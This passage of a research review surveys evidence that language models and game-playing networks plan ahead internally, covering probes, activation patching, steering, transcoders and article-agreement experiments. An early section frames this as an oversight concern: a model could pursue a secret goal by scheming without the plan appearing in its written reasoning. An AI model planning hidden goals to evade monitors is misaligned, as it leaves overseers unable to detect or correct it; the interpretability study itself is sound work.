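# Do neural networks plan ahead without writing the plan down? Evidence from language models and game-playing networks

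## What counts as planning inside a network, and how it is tested

In latent planning, a network chooses its present output because of a future goal it represents, without writing out a plan. A simple example would be a language model that writes "an" because the word "accountant" is coming. Another would be a chess network that gives up a knight because checkmate follows. Researchers always have to rule out the simpler explanation that the network picks each output from present features alone, and only appears to look ahead because training has taught it outputs that tend to work well later too. They have tried to tell the two apart in language models, in networks that play chess, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in models that must find a path through a graph or a maze.

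Whether networks can plan without writing the plan down matters for AI oversight, because reading a model's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan only if the plan appears there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, identify the risk as scheming, in which a model pursues a secret goal. Latent planning could let a model do this without alerting anyone who monitors it from outside.

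### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises that list. The numbers inside the network are its activations, and the list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. In "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head can bring information about the building forward to "in". A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, converts the scores into probabilities, and produces one token. This run from input to output is called a forward pass.

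To write another token, the model runs again with the previous one added to its input. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A longer prompt does not lift this limit the way writing a token does, since all the prompt's positions go through the same layers in parallel. A token the model has written becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it with every layer available again. Written text therefore serves as memory, like scratch paper. Chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, uses text in this way.

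Letting a model write out its steps can make a large difference. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave models a graph in which several branches of equal length leave one starting point, named the far end of one branch as the target, and asked which node to step to first. Models that learned to trace the path backwards in writing solved graphs twenty steps deep, the most the team tried, after only 20 training updates. When models had to answer in a single forward pass, none learned in training to handle more than five steps. The team asked for only the first node because that is a stricter test than asking for the whole path. A model that writes the whole path gets a new forward pass for every token, and once the first node is written, the rest of the branch follows almost trivially.

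### Heuristic, look-ahead and search

A chess puzzle illustrates the kinds of computation that might produce a good answer. It appears in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), a study of the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

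A heuristic is a rule that picks an output from present features alone. A network might learn to play knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) because of how they look on the board, without working out what follows. In this puzzle, a sensible heuristic such as keeping knights away from squares where pawns can take them would rule out the correct move, which sacrifices the knight. Look-ahead means using information about future moves, along at least one line of play, to choose the present one. A player who looks ahead here moves the knight because of the rook's later move to h4. Search is look-ahead that compares several possible lines. A player who searches would also work out where an immediate rook move leads, and would prefer the sacrifice because its line ends better.

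A ply is one player's turn. In the chess papers, "move" means a ply, so the rook's mate is the "3rd move" of the line and comes two plies after the decision.

A network can look ahead along one line of moves without searching, which involves comparing several lines. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line and left open whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several. The border between heuristics and look-ahead is also not always sharp. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes an intermediate case from reinforcement learning, the successor representation, which stores predictions of the states that are likely to follow. A system that uses these stored predictions can choose flexibly and take consequences into account without simulating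 any future at the moment of choice.

### Behaviour and probes

The weakest evidence of planning is success on a task that seems to require foresight. Sion compares it to watching someone turn left at a junction. The person may have compared two routes, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed a local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case.

Good task design removes some of these possibilities. The branches in Xu and colleagues' graphs all have the same length and shape, so nothing near the starting point reveals the answer. The team also left out graphs with only two nodes per branch, because a model can solve those by finding the node next to the target and copying it. Jenner and colleagues removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. Performance above chance on tasks like these is decent evidence of a multi-step computation, but it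 doesn't show what the network represented during that computation.

To test for planning, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's activations. For example, a probe might use the hidden state at the end of one line of verse to predict the last word of the next. Success suggests that the activations already contained that information, but a capable probe can learn to do the task itself during training.

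Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one, so the linear probe's accuracy on the real task is much stronger evidence that the activations encode part of speech.

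An untrained network gives another baseline, because a probe can decode a good deal even from random features, as Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers*. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square where the winning side's next piece would land, two plies ahead. It reached 92% on Leela and 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. For language models, ordinary prose can serve as a similar baseline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to predict eight tokens ahead in general text and found them not clearly better than guessing from word frequencies. Success at a similar distance in rhyming verse is therefore stronger evidence of planning.

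A probe can also get the right answer without detecting the information it is meant to find. Sion had a model choose between paths in small symbolic worlds, then used a probe to look for a path the model had not chosen. In one version of the test, a probe that identified the chosen path could work out the other by elimination. When the test ruled this out, the probe scored 0.521 where guessing gives 0.5, a difference well within chance. A failed probe is evidence only about that probe, at that place in the network, on that task, and Sion does not conclude that the model represented no alternatives.

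### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that passes every check shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their main task does not need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warns that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from the presence of information alone.

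Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap between probe and intervention results when they tested for planning. They gave models the first sentence of a short story and asked for a second that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model drew its choice from that position, the other animal should now have appeared. It did in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and most of the time the original animal stayed. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features might contribute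 to the choice, in which case changing only some of them would have little effect. Still, the intervention gave little evidence of the plan that the probe's score alone would have suggested.

Sion makes a finer distinction among three claims: that a network contains information about possible futures, that it actively constructs or compares them, and that the result guides its choice. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, and probes provide evidence only about the first.

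### Interventions on the activations

The replacement in the animal experiment is an instance of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the model's scores for the next word shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each activation of interest. Because the prompts share their language, grammar and need for a place name, the test can only detect information that differs between them. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate activations that carry information about the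 language.

What a patch tests depends on which run receives it. Putting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ if either of two components can do the job alone, because breaking one then has no effect, but when both are broken, restoring either one brings the behaviour back. In real models, some attention heads become active only when another head fails, and in one case the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

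Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the network then gets wrong. A common version deletes only the direction in activation space that a probe has found, and treats the resulting drop in performance as a measure of how much the network needed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this inference fails. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the fact from the second copy just as accurately. In real networks, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy after the deletion in every case Jiang tested.

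A test of whether a network needs some information has to delete directions until no linear probe can recover that information better than chance, then compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the probed directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random ones reduced it by less than 0.03. Some representations that had seemed unused accounted for most of the models' performance on the task. The test still misses information that a linear probe cannot detect.

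In steering, the researcher picks a direction that stands for a concept, adds it to the activations during the forward pass, and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. If a direction stands for the word "night", adding it in the middle of an unrelated story should make the model write that word, and perhaps a phrase such as "in the night" that leads up to it. Steering shows that a representation can drive the output, but it is less certain whether the representation does so at its natural strength. Hanna and Ameisen found that some of their steering results were sensitive to the strength they used. Ma and Rui compared steering with patching on rhymes in three large models and got the same overall result from both, though steering needed far more data.

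### Sparse features and transcoders

Patching a hidden state moves many pieces of information at once, and single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder breaks the activity into smaller parts. It is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one MLP of the model. From the MLP's input *h* it computes a much longer list *z*, almost all of whose entries are zero, and from *z* it rebuilds the MLP's output:

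*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

output ≈ *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices *W* and the vectors *b*. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and ideally each stands for one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output words whose scores it raises. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, using transcoders with 163,840 features each.

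They then connect the active features in a feature circuit, a graph that records how strongly each feature raises other features and the final scores. For the input "Someone who handles financial records is", the circuit in the 14-billion-parameter model contains features for "accountant", which raise features that favour "an". The graph is a hypothesis, which Hanna and Ameisen test by changing the planning features. They set these features to zero where the model succeeds, multiply them by five where it fails, and do the same to randomly chosen features for comparison.

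This is the most detailed evidence available, but the method has drawbacks. A transcoder only approximates the MLP, and an error term accounts for the difference. The circuit also holds attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out any effect features have on them. Ma and Rui compare the computing needed to train transcoders to a second training run, which is partly why they chose probes and patching.

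### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen build on these causal tools to define planning by what a representation causes, which a probe alone cannot show. Given an input of *n* tokens, the model plans if it has an internal representation of some later token or concept *t* that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that lead up to it and fit it. For example, the "accountant" representation has to help produce "accountant" and also make "an" more likely as the article before it.

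A model can be predictable without planning ahead. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, since the sequence never varies. But the model needs only the last number to produce the next one, so it could output 10 without having represented it in advance.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. At "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But a model can predict the intervening word, "is", without any information about which city is the capital. Unless the Austin representation helps to cause "is", the model has retrieved a fact early and has not planned towards it. The animal stories have a similar weakness. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals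 are small and curious, so the words before "fox" show no preparation for it.

Without the backward condition, almost any fact retrieved early would count as a plan. One could object that the condition is strict enough to exclude a model that holds a goal for many tokens but has no need to prepare for it, and an overseer might care about that model too.

Other studies use the term more loosely. Xu and colleagues infer latent planning from above-chance accuracy on a task without known shortcuts, but they do not identify a specific representation of the goal in the large models. In a chess network, there is no text between the present move and the goal, so the closest counterpart to backward planning is when the network represents a later move and that representation affects its choice of the present move. Patching can test for this effect directly.

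## Reading upcoming words from a language model's hidden states

### Decoding the next few words

A language model learns by predicting the next token, but its hidden states often contain information about later tokens too. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of that information can be recovered from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues took the hidden state at "in", where the model is about to write "New", and tried to read "York" and "City" from it as well.

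Their simplest method was a linear map that uses the hidden state at "in" to estimate the final hidden state one or more tokens later. The model's output layer then converts that estimate into a word. Another method used the whole model as the decoder. They copied the hidden state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If the state carries enough information about New York City, the model should write about the city even though nothing else in the prompt suggests it. A hand-written prompt may not draw the information out well, so they also trained a prompt of ten artificial tokens to do this.

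The trained prompt worked best, matching GPT-J's choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time at its best layer. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. The linear maps did little better. When the input ended in an ordinary lower-case word, two versions of them scored 20.8% and 26.4% at a middle layer, compared with 51.9% for the trained prompt. Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Accuracy on names was no higher than elsewhere, at 44%, 42% and 37% for two, three and four tokens ahead, so well-known names do not explain the result.

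These figures probably overstate how much one hidden state reveals. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The prompt methods also received the tokens in between, so the model had both the copied state and the words "New York" when it predicted "City". Even without the copied state, GPT-J can guess what follows "New York" much better than a bigram model can. A fairer baseline would give GPT-J the same words and an uninformative state.

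Even perfect predictions of later tokens from a hidden state would not explain why the state contains that information. To write "New", GPT-J has to identify the arena's location as New York City, and the same information predicts "York". The hidden state would therefore predict later tokens even if the network had done nothing to prepare for them.

### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why upcoming words can be read from hidden states. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the present position that is useful only at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes what helps with the present token, which happens to help with later tokens too, as in the New York City example.

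Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier hidden states through attention. During training, the model predicts every token of a text, and the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The gradient is the direction in which the total loss rises fastest, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and θᵢ for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. Then

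gradient = the sum of ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve the prediction at position i itself. The terms with i < j change the computation at i to improve later predictions, so they encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the i < j terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but training never adjusted those states to be useful later. If it predicts nearly as well as a normally trained model, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in loss between the two models is called the myopia gap.

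They first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a random bit. If the bit is 0, the right output is xₙ. If the bit is 1, it is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer, even though the current output doesn't depend on it, and adding the ten previous values in its second. Without that preparation, the second layer would have to compute ten sines at once. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Normally trained models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic models between 0.97 and 1.26.

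Probes confirmed that the normally trained models computed each sine in advance. A linear probe could not have calculated the sines itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. The models computed the sines in advance even when the bit was 1 only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the values were never used.

On ordinary language, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that took its earlier hidden states from the finished normal model, so all of its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. Its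 loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, which suggests that normal training gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

However, Wu and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened steadily with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They take this as a sign that larger models prepare for the future in a way small ones cannot. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2, because they started with normally trained models and then trained them further in each of the two ways. Part of the gap may come from the disruption of switching a finished model to myopic training. The 64-token passages were also too short to show longer plans.

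A small average gap can also hide large effects on particular tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design to multiply four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers, the normal model got 99% of problems right and the myopic model 26%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with meaningless zeros. This helped normal models, apparently because they used the extra positions for calculation, but it reduced the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. So the same architecture pre-caches heavily when a task requires it. If only a few words in a text need preparation, failing to prepare for them would barely affect the average loss.

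In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it does not help yet. They trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and traced how it came to represent squares that do not affect the next move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. On their measure of influence, the 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching.

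They also trained tiny language models on children's stories, and the myopic version did much worse, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53. That gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, even though these models should be too small to pre-cache much. A difference in method may account for some of the gap. Wu and colleagues let the myopic model learn how to read earlier hidden states, and only stopped it from adjusting the states themselves. Rofin and colleagues, by their description, cut the gradient one step later, after the attention layer has processed the earlier states. Their myopic models therefore had less opportunity to learn to read earlier states, and a model that reads those states poorly would have a higher loss even if they contained everything it needed.

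Rofin and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, bears more directly on whether decoded words are a sign of planning. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on all later ones. A feature that mostly affects later tokens is probably pre-cached. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on the pre-cached features than on those used to predict the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

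The growing gap in Pythia and the result on Gemma are compatible. A model may prepare information for later that does not correspond to any particular upcoming word, while the upcoming words that a linear map can read are mostly by-products. Steering Gemma towards the most strongly pre-cached features made it write more code and punctuation, so preparation may matter most in text with a formal structure.

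### Probing for properties of a whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to predict features of a model's entire answer from its hidden states on the prompt, before it had written anything. They used eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them tuned to follow instructions. The probes were trained to predict the length of the answer, the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether it would answer a hard question correctly, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

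For the instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual length of the answers and 0.82 with the actual number of reasoning steps. A correlation of 1 would mean that a probe put all the answers in the right order. When Dong and colleagues tested the probes on a different set of prompts from the one used for training, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66, so the probes had partly learned patterns specific to each dataset. On the other four attributes, the probes did better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the remaining two attributes.

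Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a lot about the answer can be predicted from the prompt. A person reading a maths problem can make a fair guess at how many steps it will take, and a probe can do the same if the hidden state encodes how hard the problem is. The model is even less likely to be planning whether its answer will be correct. A probe that recognises hard questions will often predict that the model will answer incorrectly, but the model has not planned to do so. A better baseline would predict the same attributes from the text of the prompt alone, or from the activations of a different model.

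Dong and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own forecasts. In separate runs, they asked each model to estimate the length of its answer or name the animal in advance. The probes were far more accurate. This shows that the models cannot report everything their hidden states contain, but it does not show whether those states contain a plan for the answer or only a description of the question.

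Dong and colleagues guarded against another shortcut. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could distinguish "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French, without any information about the answer. To keep the opening words from revealing the answer, they told the models to explain first and choose an option afterwards. The multiple-choice result is therefore the most interesting of the six for oversight, because information about the final choice was available before the written reasoning began. However, the model may have worked out an answer while reading the question, and the probe cannot show whether that early answer influenced the explanation or the final choice. They leave such causal tests to future work.

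Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the answer. For the animal and for correctness, accuracy was high at the start, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global outline, followed by more local writing and then a return to the plan. But they had trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so accuracy could also have dipped because the same information took a different form later in the text.

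### Does the probed animal determine the story?

Hanna and Ameisen object that successful probing of this kind is not evidence of planning. Their replacement experiment with the animal stories supports the objection. Overwriting the last token of the prompt changed the animal in fewer than 30% of stories, and rarely to the animal from the other prompt.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the model chose an animal at that position and later used that choice. The replacement covered every layer, so it removed whatever the probe had read there, regardless of how the model stored it.

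But the experiment left the rest of the prompt untouched, including the story's opening sentence, which the model could still attend to as it wrote. The model may have stored its choice of animal at several positions, in which case the patch removed only one copy. Or it may not have chosen an animal until it had to name one, and then picked one that suited the opening. If a story begins at a pond, a duck is a likely character, so a probe could predict "duck" from information about the pond even if the model had not yet chosen an animal. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the information about the animal at every position in the prompt while leaving the rest of the opening sentence as it was.

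Given this objection, the probe does not prove that the model had a plan, though the model may still have had one. The objection also does not settle the other five attributes, which Hanna and Ameisen did not test. The multiple-choice answers in particular need their own intervention, because a model that has worked out an answer early might use it even if a model writing a story does not settle on a fox early.

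### How far ahead the information reaches

Probes trained to predict a specific upcoming word quickly lose accuracy as the word gets further away. Ma and Rui had three open models continue passages from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. They trained linear probes on 1,000 passages to predict the token a given number of places ahead, and tested them on another 200. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's five best guesses. At every layer of all three models, accuracy fell steadily with distance and overlapped the word-frequency baseline at eight tokens. With about 21,000 test tokens, the margin of error was about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to have hidden much of an effect.

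The eight-token limit applies to this kind of probe, and a better decoder might read further ahead. A linear probe must learn to recognise a very large vocabulary from only 1,000 passages. In GPT-J, the trained prompt recovered much more than the linear maps did, but it also received an extra token, so the comparison is uneven.

Dong and colleagues' results extend over hundreds of tokens, but they concern much coarser information. A question can largely determine how long its answer will be, even if the hundredth word remains undetermined until the model has written most of the words before it. Dong and colleagues also cite intermediate evidence from Pochinkov and others, which suggests that hidden states at a change of subject may contain information about the next paragraph.

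Ordinary prose seldom requires a model to choose a particular word eight tokens early, so the control is weak evidence of what a model can do when the text requires it. Rhyming verse does require this, and Ma and Rui's probes predicted the rhyme word far better at about the same distance.

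## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun: commitment a few words ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. "Someone who handles financial records is" could continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", and a language model has to write the article first. If it reliably picks the right article, it must have some information about the noun while it is still at "is". Knowing the noun helps to predict the next token, so even myopic training would reward a model for working out the noun, and pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense isn't required.

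### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks around choices like this and gave them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The a/an task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and the correct article is "an" for 105 of them. In the is/are task, a typical input is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model has to choose the verb before it gives the number. In the el/la task, which is in Spanish, the model has to choose the article that matches the gender of the noun after it. For example, it should complete "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) with "el pulpo" (the octopus).

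A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the a/an examples right, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of examples needing "an" in which the model writes it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 0.8 for "an". Recall for "an" was lower in the 4B and 8B models and zero in the two smallest, which wrote "a" every time.

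On the is/are task, the small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. The small ones usually gave it even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". When the models had to choose the verb themselves, the two smallest failed on examples that needed "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B upwards got them all right.

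### Deleting and amplifying the noun

Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features automatically so they could test across the whole dataset whether features for the coming noun lead to the right article, as in the "accountant" circuit. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the input and either raised the score of the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing that word.

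When a model had chosen the right article, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where "an" was right, but had little effect where "a" was right. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where it was right, even in the 4B and 8B models, but again did almost nothing for "a". Zeroing the same number of random features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them did not help.

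The effects appear almost only for "an" because "a" is the default. "A" is much more common in English, and a model with no information about the noun will tend to write it, so deleting that information changes little. To write "an", the model needs something to override the default. The is/are results follow the same pattern, with "are" as the default and effects only on "is". The evidence for planning therefore covers only the rarer form. When a model correctly writes "a", it may have used the noun or just written the default, and these interventions do not show which.

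The number of active planning features helps explain the effect of model size. On "an" examples, the two smallest models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed, and the 14B model had many either way. So the mid-sized models seem to fail at least partly because they do not activate the noun strongly enough before the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their loss, such as always writing "a".

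An "accountant" feature could favour "an" in a less interesting way, if its direction in activation space happened to resemble the one that the output layer maps to "an". The feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, with no further step from noun to article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all other features at their original values, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

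### Is "an accountant" a single phrase?

One could object that a model may store "an accountant" as a single unit that takes more than one token to write. Writing "an" would then just start the phrase, and the model would not have to work back from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase they are much less likely to have stored as a unit. That is a reasonable answer for the verb, but it leaves open how the models choose the article.

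Invented words provide a more direct test, since a model cannot have stored a phrase containing a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran this test on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which tokens enter the network, to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound. They used only training words whose first letter matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier was then tested on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", and it got 41 out of 41 right on Llama, 39 out of 41 on Qwen and 49 out of 50 on Gemma, so it had found a direction for sound and not just spelling.

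Kim and Lee next made 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words, varying only how far each one pointed in the vowel direction. They put each embedding into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had the models translate it into English. As the embedding moved from a typical consonant value to a typical vowel value, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The preference for "a" was stronger than the preference for "an", as in Qwen-3.

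This is good evidence that stored phrases don't fully explain the choice of article. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the prompt already contained the noun and the model only had to fit an article to it. Kim and Lee also used the *Future Lens* method to examine the position where the model predicts the article. They report that the model forecasts the word after the article there and chooses "a" or "an" by that word's first sound.

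All three models are far smaller than 14 billion parameters. The two results are compatible, because Kim and Lee measured shifts in probability, whereas recall depends only on which article the model writes. The 14B threshold is therefore best read as the size at which Qwen-3 reliably overcomes its bias toward "a" on this task. Smaller models can still use the upcoming noun to some extent when choosing the article.

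### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The Spanish results were much weaker. Recall for "la", the rarer article in the dataset, improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the small effect mainly to a lack of planning features to change. The features they did find responded to the target word in English, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help in choosing the article. They suspect that Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish.

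A small experiment in Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, fits that explanation. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words, then suppressed the planning features of one sentence and added those of another. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest in 52%. When they allowed only direct effects, the results were about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a direct link probably explains part of the effect. Ten sentences are also too few to show much about Chinese in general.

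### Steering the answer to a question

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested the choice of article in 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering instead of transcoders, which made it practical to cover so many models. Their questions each suggest one noun from a pair, such as "elephant" and "whale", where one noun takes "an" and the other "a". For each noun, they averaged the activations at a token near the end of 13 questions. The vector for steering from "elephant" to "whale" is then

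*s* = 1.5 × (average for "whale" questions − average for "elephant" questions)

They added *s* at one layer, on one token of a new question about elephants, before the model began its answer. If the answer changed to "whale", that would be evidence of forward planning, and if the article changed from "an" to "a", that would be evidence of backward planning.

Both changes occurred in all 23 models, though to different degrees. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a direct question about it would. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues conclude that the models probably spread the planned answer across several positions and layers, so changing one of them is not enough.

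The shift in articles may not show that the model uses the noun to choose the article. All the "elephant" questions lead to "an" and all the "whale" questions to "a", so the steering vector may also carry information about the article and could change it directly. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would help to check this, as would a version of Hanna and Ameisen's freezing test.

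Maar and colleagues addressed a related problem in a small is/are experiment on Gemma 3 27B. One question reads "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer begins "Now there". When the team steered the model towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. The steering must have affected the number as well as the verb, because the model never wrote "1" when the team supplied "is" without steering.

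That question was unusually favourable. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced "3". We would expect these results if the vector mostly encoded whether the answer was singular or plural, and very little about the number itself. Maar and colleagues call the evidence for planning here suggestive, which seems right.

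### Planning and improvisation in code

Writing code can require a model to prepare further ahead, because an early choice of function or bracket limits what can follow. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study short Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they reconstruct the same activations they take as input.

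Their definition of planning has two criteria. A feature meets the first, future-token encoding, if a token that the model writes later is among those whose scores the feature raises most. It meets the second, precursor influence, if suppressing it at an earlier position has three effects once the model continues writing:

- the next token changes;
- at least one token between that one and the later token changes;
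- the later token disappears from the output.

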